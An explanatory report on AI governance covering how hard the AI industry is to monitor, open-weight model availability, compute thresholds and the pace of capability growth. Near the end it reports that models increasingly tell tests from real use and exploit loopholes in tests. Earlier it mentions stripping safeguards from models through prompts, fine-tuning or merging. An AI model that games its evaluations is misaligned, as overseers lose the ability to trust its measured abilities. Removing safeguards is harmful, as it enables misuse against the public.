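# The difficulty of monitoring the AI industry and the availability of AI models as governance risk factors

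## What monitoring and model availability mean

Governments find the risks of AI harder to manage when they cannot monitor the AI industry and when capable models are widely available. Monitoring means finding out who develops or uses AI, with what resources and to what effect, and checking their claims about it. Availability concerns who can obtain and run a model. Some models never leave the company that built them, while anyone with an internet connection can download others and keep them.

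Both conditions are risk factors, meaning that they make harm more likely or harder to prevent without being harms themselves. A lack of smoke alarms, for example, does not start a fire but will probably make one more damaging. Being a risk factor does not necessarily make a condition bad on balance. Downloadable models also let independent researchers look for flaws, hospitals and law firms keep their data on their own machines, and speakers of small languages adapt a model when no company would do it for them.

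### How a model is made and used

Most current AI models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. To set the weights, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and uses software to adjust every weight slightly so that the error shrinks. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the basic task is to predict the next token. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights that can be copied like any other file.

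The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. Pre-training, which needs the most computation, lasts weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and gives the model its broad knowledge. Some developers own the chips and others rent them from cloud companies. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that changes how the existing model behaves, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

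There is a cheaper way to acquire some of the same abilities. In distillation a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and because the method needs only outputs, it can work on a model whose weights its owner keeps secret. It cannot by itself push the frontier forward, since a stronger model has to exist first. (A frontier model is one among the most capable in existence at a given date.)

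Inference means running a trained model to get outputs from it. People outside the company gain access to inference in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer, and customers send requests to the developer's computers through a website or a programming interface. The developer can record or filter those requests, ban a customer, or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, people can download the weights, modify them, and run them on hardware they choose. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights, and a few developers publish training data and code along with the weights. In internal deployment, only the company itself uses the model, often for some time before any release. Theft could also make a closed model available, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as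 of December 2025.

### Training compute

The usual measure of the size of a training run is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

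Take the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports a consistent figure. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend at that time implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Llama 3.1's training run was very large for 2024 but is no longer exceptional.

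The same quantity can also be calculated from the hardware. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act let them multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips achieved. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each managing about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 67 days of continuous use. The two methods rely on different evidence, which matters to anyone checking a company's figures. Often only the developer knows N and D, but a cloud company that rented out the chips will know how many there were and for how long.

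The formula needs adjusting for many newer models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N should count only the parameters each token uses. The formula also needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards good outputs, which takes more compute per token because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each generated token, or ten when a second copy of the model serves as a reference.

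The harder problem is deciding what compute to include in the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a developer who distils a model should count the compute used to develop the teacher model. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. The European Commission lets companies exclude the teacher's compute. A developer could therefore give two honest figures for the same model that differ by far more than the 30 per cent margin of error the Commission allows.

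Training compute, even if measured perfectly, would be only a rough guide to what a model can do. Capability gains have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from letting models work longer on each answer, and better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. Lawmakers have nevertheless based rules on compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin, partly because a developer can estimate the number before the model exists.

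### Training a model and running it

Running one copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, for example, fills about 810 gigabytes at the standard two bytes per weight. A server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the Llama Team ran the model on two servers, with 16 chips in all. Training used up to 16,384 chips, about a thousand times as many.

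Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Training requires 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and finishing in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips working together. Running a trained copy requires enough memory to hold the weights and about 2N operations per token. The computation used to train Llama 3.1 could therefore run a finished copy through about 47 trillion tokens, three times its training data.

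Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, describes the same pattern for frontier models generally. Training one takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. Barnett therefore considers training a far better place to intervene than use. To prevent the training of a dangerous model, an authority has to watch a modest number of very large sites. Once copies of the model are circulating, it would have to watch every small cluster that could run one.

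That conclusion needs qualifying, because inference takes little computing power only when someone runs one copy of a model, or a few. A company that answers millions of people needs data centres for inference as well as for training, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI computing already went into inference. Someone with 16 chips can run the model, but not on that scale. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use even more computing power on each task. Barnett concedes that if some dangerous feat required enormous amounts of inference, it might be possible only on clusters large enough for governments to watch. How reassuring this is depends on the harm. Designing one piece of malicious software may take one copy of a model and some time, whereas a fraud aimed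 at millions of people at once would take much more computing power.

### What an overseer can watch

An overseer, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or an international body, could monitor chips and data centres, training runs, the models inside companies, model releases, and how models are used.

Chips and data centres are the most tangible parts of the AI industry. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI hardware is detectable, that its owner can keep others from using it, that its capacity is easy to measure, and that very few firms make it. These things are less true of data, algorithms and trained models. The hardware also uses a lot of power. Meta's chips drew up to 700 watts each, and with Epoch AI's standard allowances for servers and cooling, the Llama run comes to roughly 23 megawatts, the demand of a small town. But a count of chips shows only what their owner could do, because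 the same data centre can train a new model, run an existing one or forecast the weather.

To learn which of these is happening, an overseer has to find out who is training which models, with how much compute and for what purpose. Monitoring training runs gives the earliest warning of a new model, before anyone, including its developer, knows exactly what it will be able to do.

Tests on the finished model begin to answer that question, but they usually take place inside the company, so outsiders see little at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and officials have limited knowledge of how companies build, test and protect their most advanced models, especially models deployed internally. According to Sastry and colleagues, before an October 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements, the United States government typically learned of a new advanced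 model when the public did.

A release is much easier to notice because it is public. An overseer can read the licence, test the safeguards (the refusals, filters and user bans meant to prevent harmful use) and compare the model with the developer's claims about it. Most harm from misuse would appear in the last stage, when people use the model. The developer's records contain the evidence of how a closed model is used, but an open-weight model running on private machines may leave no record that anyone else can reach.

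Early signs therefore leave time to act but reveal little about harm, and the clearest evidence of harm tends to arrive late. Monitoring everything would also be a poor solution, because records of use contain people's private questions and companies' secrets. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any such scheme, although they favour more visibility.

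### Seeing and acting

Monitoring differs from control, which is the power to change what happens. Sastry and colleagues make this distinction by treating visibility and enforcement as separate capacities of government, alongside the ability to steer resources towards some projects and away from others.

Suppose a country's regulator can monitor the whole AI industry but has no power to intervene. Its staff know where every chip is and read every test result. They learn that a company is about to publish a model which, by the company's own tests, helps beginners break into hospital networks. They can call the company, warn the hospitals, and count the downloads after the release, but they can't stop the company from publishing the model.

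A regulator might have the power to close any data centre and forbid any release but learn about AI only from newspapers. It could wait for a disaster and punish whoever seemed responsible, or it could ban whole classes of models, stopping many harmless projects to prevent one dangerous one.

Neither regulator can match its response to the danger, but both are of some use. Hospitals that get a week's warning can repair some of their systems, and a company may behave better if it fears a penalty, even from an agency that knows less than it pretends to.

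A government can be unaware of some AI models and, at the same time, unable to control others. When a company keeps a powerful model to itself, the state may have ample legal authority over the company but not know the model exists. When a developer has published a model's weights, the state can download and study the model but cannot recall the copies. Industry secrecy therefore mainly weakens monitoring, while open availability mainly weakens control, although it also makes monitoring harder.

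The two factors also make each other worse. While a model stays closed, one company operates it and has records of what its customers asked for, so a regulator knows where to send a question or an order. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them and can buy or rent a few chips can operate the model too. Nobody has a complete list of these people, and the hardware they need to run the model or fine-tune it for a new purpose is too modest to stand out in electricity or chip sales data. If the industry was already hard to monitor, the regulator may first learn what the model can do only after the weights are published, when it can no longer send an order to a single operator.

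## How dispersed AI development is

A regulator can question or give orders to only the people it can find, so much of its reach depends on how many people develop AI, where they work and how much equipment they need. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) argued that AI research and development can be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque, which makes it harder to regulate than the dangerous industries of the twentieth century.

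### Scherer's four features

AI development can be discreet, meaning that it needs little visible infrastructure. Scherer pointed out that anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a garage or a dorm room. Development can also be diffuse, meaning that the people working on a single component may be far apart and need not belong to the same organisation, or to any. It can be discrete, or done in separate parts, because people may design the components of a system in different places and at different times without consciously coordinating. Finally, it can be opaque, meaning that the makers may keep a system's inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to work them out by taking the product apart.

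One of his examples was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On a single day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to it. Some listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India on their profiles, while others gave no location. People who contribute to such a library often cannot know who will use it or for what.

Nuclear plants, chemical works and car factories were easier to find than AI development is. Only governments and large corporations could afford to build them, and their operators had to be on site. Regulators therefore had little trouble identifying who was creating a risk and where, and they could also understand the product. A car has about 30,000 parts, but its designers, its manufacturer and an ordinary mechanic all know how the parts work together.

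Scherer expected dispersed development to cause problems for regulators before any harm and for courts afterward. Participants in one project might live in different countries and have no contract with each other, and a company that disliked its own country's rules could move the work abroad. After an accident, a court might face a long list of contributors, some of whom had finished their part years before anyone thought of the system that caused the damage.

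Scherer did not think the problem was hopeless, because courts already divide blame among the makers of car parts, and a legislature could require companies to publish the code of systems they sell. A commentary on his article from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, rated diffuseness and opacity the most serious of the four problems. It rated diffuseness so highly because dealing with it requires international coordination, which has a poor record on climate change. On discreetness, Scherer wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial to advanced AI, national governments and large corporations might be the only bodies able to build it for many years.

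### The visible frontier

That forecast was right about the most capable models, which need far more computing power than anyone could run at home. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company disclosures collected in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The later figure is enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes and about 80 times what Meta needed to train Llama 3.1.

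A handful of companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* These estimates draw on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of chips in a category called "Other", and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which a regulator might most want to know about.

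Very large models also come from few developers. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk. They came from 12 developers in four countries: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both American, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. These counts are minimums because the list stops in mid-2025, does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and leaves out 22 models that might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

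The totals will be higher now and will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Even 306 models would be few enough for an agency to keep a file on each.

Frontier AI development no longer goes unnoticed, but much about it is still undisclosed. Epoch AI labelled only nine of its 33 estimates of training compute high-precision. For many of the others, the developer had published too little, so the researchers inferred compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

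### The long tail

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Users created about 100,000 of them in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. The site had 13 million users by the end of 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

Many of these models are derivatives, which users make by fine-tuning or compressing an existing model, or merging it with another, and then upload. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 151,448 derivatives on the site by August 2026, and users were adding 180 to 210 more each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), was more than 300,000, so estimates differ even for the best-known family of open models.

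The raw totals exaggerate the amount of independent development. Of the 2.9 million models that Erfan and colleagues found, only 97,940, about 3 per cent, had more than 100 downloads. The rest may include abandoned experiments, student exercises and near-copies. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the descent of 109,211 models and found that 90 per cent came from just 161 base models. One chain of fine-tuning was 40 steps long, but long chains were rare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models at least two derivations from the original accounted for only 7 per cent of downloads.

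An overseer tracing these family trees would have to rely heavily on what uploaders chose to record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) studied 1.9 million models on the site and found a base model listed for 29.6 per cent and training data for 7.1 per cent. Some of the others had no base model to list because they were trained from scratch, but that does not explain the whole gap. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reconstructed missing records and found that uploaders had substantially under-reported fine-tuning. With the reconstructed records, the number of chains along which a licence could be traced from model to model rose from 60,965 to 131,356.

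Scherer's description of discrete development fits this part of the industry better than it fit software in 2016. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models and found families with many generations of derivatives, some including models with more than one parent. A person who merges two models may have had no contact with the developers of either.

### Five routes to proliferation

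If large data centres made frontier AI development visible, it matters whether developers will keep needing them. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Edward Kembery (2024) argued that governments had based their plans on the assumption, which he called Big Compute, that dangerous abilities would come from a few expensive models at a few traceable sites. He described five ways this could stop being true. More than two years later, some have progressed much further than others.

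The first was small models. Kembery cited a projection that, as methods improved, the cost of reaching a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. On that trend, matching the best model of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029. Barnett reports estimates that better algorithms alone reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so the projection was right that costs would fall and may have underestimated how fast. However, the range is too wide to say when any particular ability will be achievable on a home computer.

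Another concern was that models could stay hidden because they fell below a reporting threshold, exceeded it without being properly reported, or were outside the country whose rules would have covered them. Kembery cited a mysterious system called "gpt2", briefly the strongest on a public leaderboard, which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is difficult to assess whether this expectation was correct, because successfully hidden models can't be counted. Epoch AI's 22 borderline cases offer some support, since they show that outsiders can know a model exists without knowing which side of a threshold it falls on.

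The evidence is much clearer for augmented models, which are existing models that people make more capable, or strip of their safeguards, through clever prompts, fine-tuning or merging. Kembery cited research in which such techniques improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1 per cent of the cost. He concluded that regulators should not think only about a frontier, because an old model can become dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it. The number of derivatives on Hugging Face shows that people modify models on a very large scale, but not that many of the modifications are dangerous, and most are probably mundane.

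Decentralised computing has made the least progress. In principle, people could train a large model on chips spread across many sites, each too small to attract attention. Kembery acknowledged that this hardly mattered in 2024. Akash, a marketplace where people rent out spare chips, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips at the time, while one mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Barnett, writing in 2026, still treats distributed training as a possible future threat to oversight, and notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

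The last route was open-weight models. In July 2024, Kembery thought an open-weight model might soon lead the field. He was nearly right, but open models have instead followed closely behind, with an average lag of about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

These routes can be combined. The user of an open-weight model avoids the cost of training, can improve the model through augmentation, and can run it on a home computer if it is small enough. The slow progress of decentralised training therefore protects oversight less than it might seem to.

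### A data centre and a stranger

Suppose a company builds a data centre that draws one gigawatt. An overseer can detect the site from satellite images or electricity use, and can usually find out who owns it. The power draw also gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. One gigawatt would therefore support about 700,000 H100s:

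10⁹ watts ÷ (2 × 700 watts) ≈ 714,000 chips

When Meta trained Llama 3.1, its chips each performed about 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, these chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about ten hours and 10²⁶ in about four days. A real run on so many chips would probably be less efficient, but newer chips do more work per watt. Either way, the overseer now knows that this site could train a frontier model.

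A company with many AI chips may be using them for something other than training models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and serving users, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Google may be using its chips to train a model, select advertisements or serve a cloud customer. This is one reason the estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while the estimate for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ranges only from 551,000 to 700,000.

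Knowing who owns a data centre may not show who is responsible for what happens there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and Epoch AI notes that some data centres have several owners. But owners know who their tenants are, so an overseer has an address and a company to question, which is about what a nuclear inspector in the 1970s would have started with.

Now take an anonymous person who downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of fraudulent emails. The formula for training compute gives:

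6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about one twenty-millionth of 10²⁵. A single H100 running at the same speed as Meta's would need around 20 minutes. A cloud company would see a short, cheap, ordinary rental, and if the person already owned a suitable chip, they would not need to rent one.

If this person uploads the new model, the overseer has at least an account name and a file to examine. GPT-4chan, a model that its maker trained on racist hate speech, came to public attention this way. Kembery reports that users downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was taken down, and its removal did not affect those copies. If the person never uploads the model, the overseer may learn nothing until fraudulent emails start to arrive, and the emails may not show which model wrote them, let alone who was running it.

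The overseer can, however, download the original model, fine-tune it on similar emails, and estimate what the stranger could have achieved. Nobody could do this for 2.9 million models, but a well-funded agency could do it for the 161 from which most of the traced derivatives descend. The agency would learn a good deal about the danger this way, but not who posed it.

### Whether a few firms are enough

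Some people would conclude that the dispersal hardly matters. New abilities appear first in frontier models, only a few companies can afford to train those models, and most of the chips belong to these companies or to the ones they rent computing power from. They would argue that regulators who watch these companies closely can leave the millions of hobbyists, students and small businesses alone. This is close to what Scherer himself hoped for in 2016, when he noted that large, highly visible companies were buying up AI start-ups. Focusing on these companies also has the great advantage of sparing harmless people paperwork and surveillance.

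"A few firms" could mean either the leading AI developers or the largest owners of AI computing power. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. The five largest owners account for more, but 29 per cent of the total is still in other hands. Barnett points out that even when most chips are easy to track, the untracked remainder can be large enough for a dangerous training run. One per cent of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 equals about 61,000 H100s, nearly four times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

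The more serious reply is that other companies catch up through better methods or distillation, and some of them publish their weights. The lag averages four months, so a regulator that tests a new closed model in January should expect the public to be able to download a model of broadly similar ability by about May. That average is for general ability, so a specific dangerous skill could spread sooner or later. The company that publishes the weights may also be in another country, where the regulator has no authority.

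The reply is convincing about control, because watching a few firms does not let a government decide who will have an ability a year from now. It is a weaker objection to watching them for early warning, because a government can see an ability at the frontier before everyone has it. A regulator that learned what a model could do on the day of its release would have about four months' warning, and it would have longer if it could see the model while the company was still testing it.

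## How speed makes information and rules out of date

Four months' warning of what the public will be able to download is useful only if a government can measure the new ability and respond within that time. Three delays make this difficult. An ability appears in a model before anyone outside the company has measured it. Lawmakers or regulators then need time to turn the measurement into a rule. The adopted rule then takes time to change what companies do, because most laws give companies time to prepare and the regulator has to hire people who can enforce it.

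The EU's AI Act shows how long the last two delays can be. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched 19 months later. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for developers of these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and two years after the Act became law.

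Taking five years to write a rule does little harm if what the rule covers hardly changes in that time. Lift safety rules written that slowly, for example, would still fit most lifts.

### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

Legal scholars were concerned long before ChatGPT that law was falling behind technology, a mismatch they call the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. He expected some problems to fall under obsolete rules and others to escape meaningful oversight.

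*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) pointed out that legislatures and regulators struggle both to keep up with AI and to translate legal requirements into technical ones. Even if a parliament passed a law in a week requiring AI models to be safe, engineers would not know which test a model had to pass.

Acting earlier is not a simple solution either. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses the pacing problem alongside the Collingridge dilemma, which dates from 1980. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course but do not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

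The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar choice, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is harder for AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. Waiting may not even resolve the uncertainty, since much of the new evidence will describe models that companies have already replaced.

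### Measuring the speed of change

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, has some of the best public data on this speed. The institute, a government research body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without help.

Each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The institute defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. Its researchers timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then run each model on the tasks and calculate its time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed on four out of five similar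 tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself took. The researchers fit an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

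The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps these numbers comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the researchers cannot calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the suite can no longer measure the full extent of the best models' abilities.

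The doubling time looks fairly solid for the period it covers. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When the institute applied its 80 per cent standard to data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software engineering, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The study found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus borrowed METR's method, so the agreement between the results does not rule out a flaw in the method.

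The estimates also illustrate the first delay. The AI Security Institute published the eight-month figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 and nearly halved it within two months. Two models had already exceeded the new estimate when the institute published it.

An overseer can fall behind even when a company releases nothing. The institute had already tested Mythos Preview when it received a newer version of the model. The newer version completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks. It solved the harder one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

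### An eighteen-month wait

If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a wait of w months it grows by a factor of 2^(w/d). Eighteen months is a realistic wait: most measures in one draft bill before the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would take that long to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). With a doubling time of 4.7 months:

2^(18 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 14

The tasks that models can complete would therefore become about 14 times longer between the law's passage and the date it takes effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to nearly four hours at that rate. The factor would be almost 5 with a doubling time of eight months, and the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months would give factors from 21 down to 12.

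In practice, the change came much faster. Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks by May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release.

The calculation covers only the last delay. Adding the years a legislature may spend on the text would produce enormous factors, but they would mean little, since nobody has evidence that the trend will last that long and the tests could not measure the result. A safer conclusion is that lawmakers who describe what today's models can do should expect the description to be wrong when the law takes effect.

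### How a compute threshold erodes

Compute thresholds avoid this problem because they describe the training run rather than the model's abilities. Their weakness is algorithmic progress, the steady fall in the compute that a given capability requires.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. A law with a threshold of T catches that capability today. To catch the same capability after t years, the threshold has to fall to:

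T ÷ g^t

Take a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, g = 3 and a period of two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute and stay far below the original threshold. With as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the training run would take 20 days instead of about six months.

The result depends heavily on where g lies in Barnett's range of 3 to 60:

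| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Threshold needed after one year | Threshold needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months |
| 10 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 7 months |

After two years at g = 3, an overseer would still be looking for large data centres. At g = 60, someone with 16 H100 chips could do the training in about 50 days, and no realistic monitoring system would find them.

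Much of the support for the low figure comes from one study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. This is a factor of 2.83 a year, which later authors often round to 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. It adds that hardware provides about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given capability about fifteenfold in two years.

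The figure of 3 also leaves out improvements that developers make after pre-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these contribute a further factor of 3 a year, which would make g about 9.

A more direct approach is to look for models that match earlier ones with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) grouped models of similar estimated capability and identified those that used less training compute than any before them. The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data, and the wide range of results supports that judgment.

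There is also reason to doubt that g is constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones, so much of the measured progress may have happened because companies were spending more on compute each year. If this is right, a developer with a small cluster gains less than average from better algorithms, and thresholds go out of date more slowly for the small developers who are hardest to monitor. The finding rests partly on extrapolation and provides little evidence about gains after pre-training, so it weakens the case for the highest values of g but doesn't establish a lower one.

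Lawmakers also have to decide what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall over time. One meant to cover only the most capable models has to rise, because the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by around 4.5 times a year since 2010. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the first threshold would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years with g = 3, and the second would be about 2 × 10²⁷, more than 180 times higher. A law with one fixed number will gradually cover more models that are no longer exceptional and miss smaller ones that have acquired the dangerous ability. The same provision would then lead to both of Marchant's consequences, obsolete rules and missing ones.

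### Evaluators and companies

How long the first delay lasts depends on who measures and how much time they get. The AI Security Institute, a well-funded public evaluator, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and access to leading models before release. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for it, nearly two years' worth of its current funding (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

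The companies have far more money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so one day's revenue is roughly twice the institute's yearly budget. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An evaluator does not need to match this, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But the institute's staff have to cover the models of several companies and study risks ranging from cyberattacks to the manipulation of public opinion.

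More money cannot give evaluators more time before a release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). At that pace, an evaluator that used the full 30 days for every model would be testing two or three from this one company at any time.

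Some of those models may be closely related, and an evaluator could reasonably give them a shorter test. But the evaluator would first have to know which models differed enough to need a full test, and the newer version of Mythos Preview shows that even a model with the same name can produce new results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

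### What the trends can't show

A time horizon 14 times longer does not make a model 14 times more dangerous. The AI Security Institute's tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires, and its simulated networks have no defenders. The simulated attacker also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute says that its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems. Defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so more capable models could make some organisations safer.

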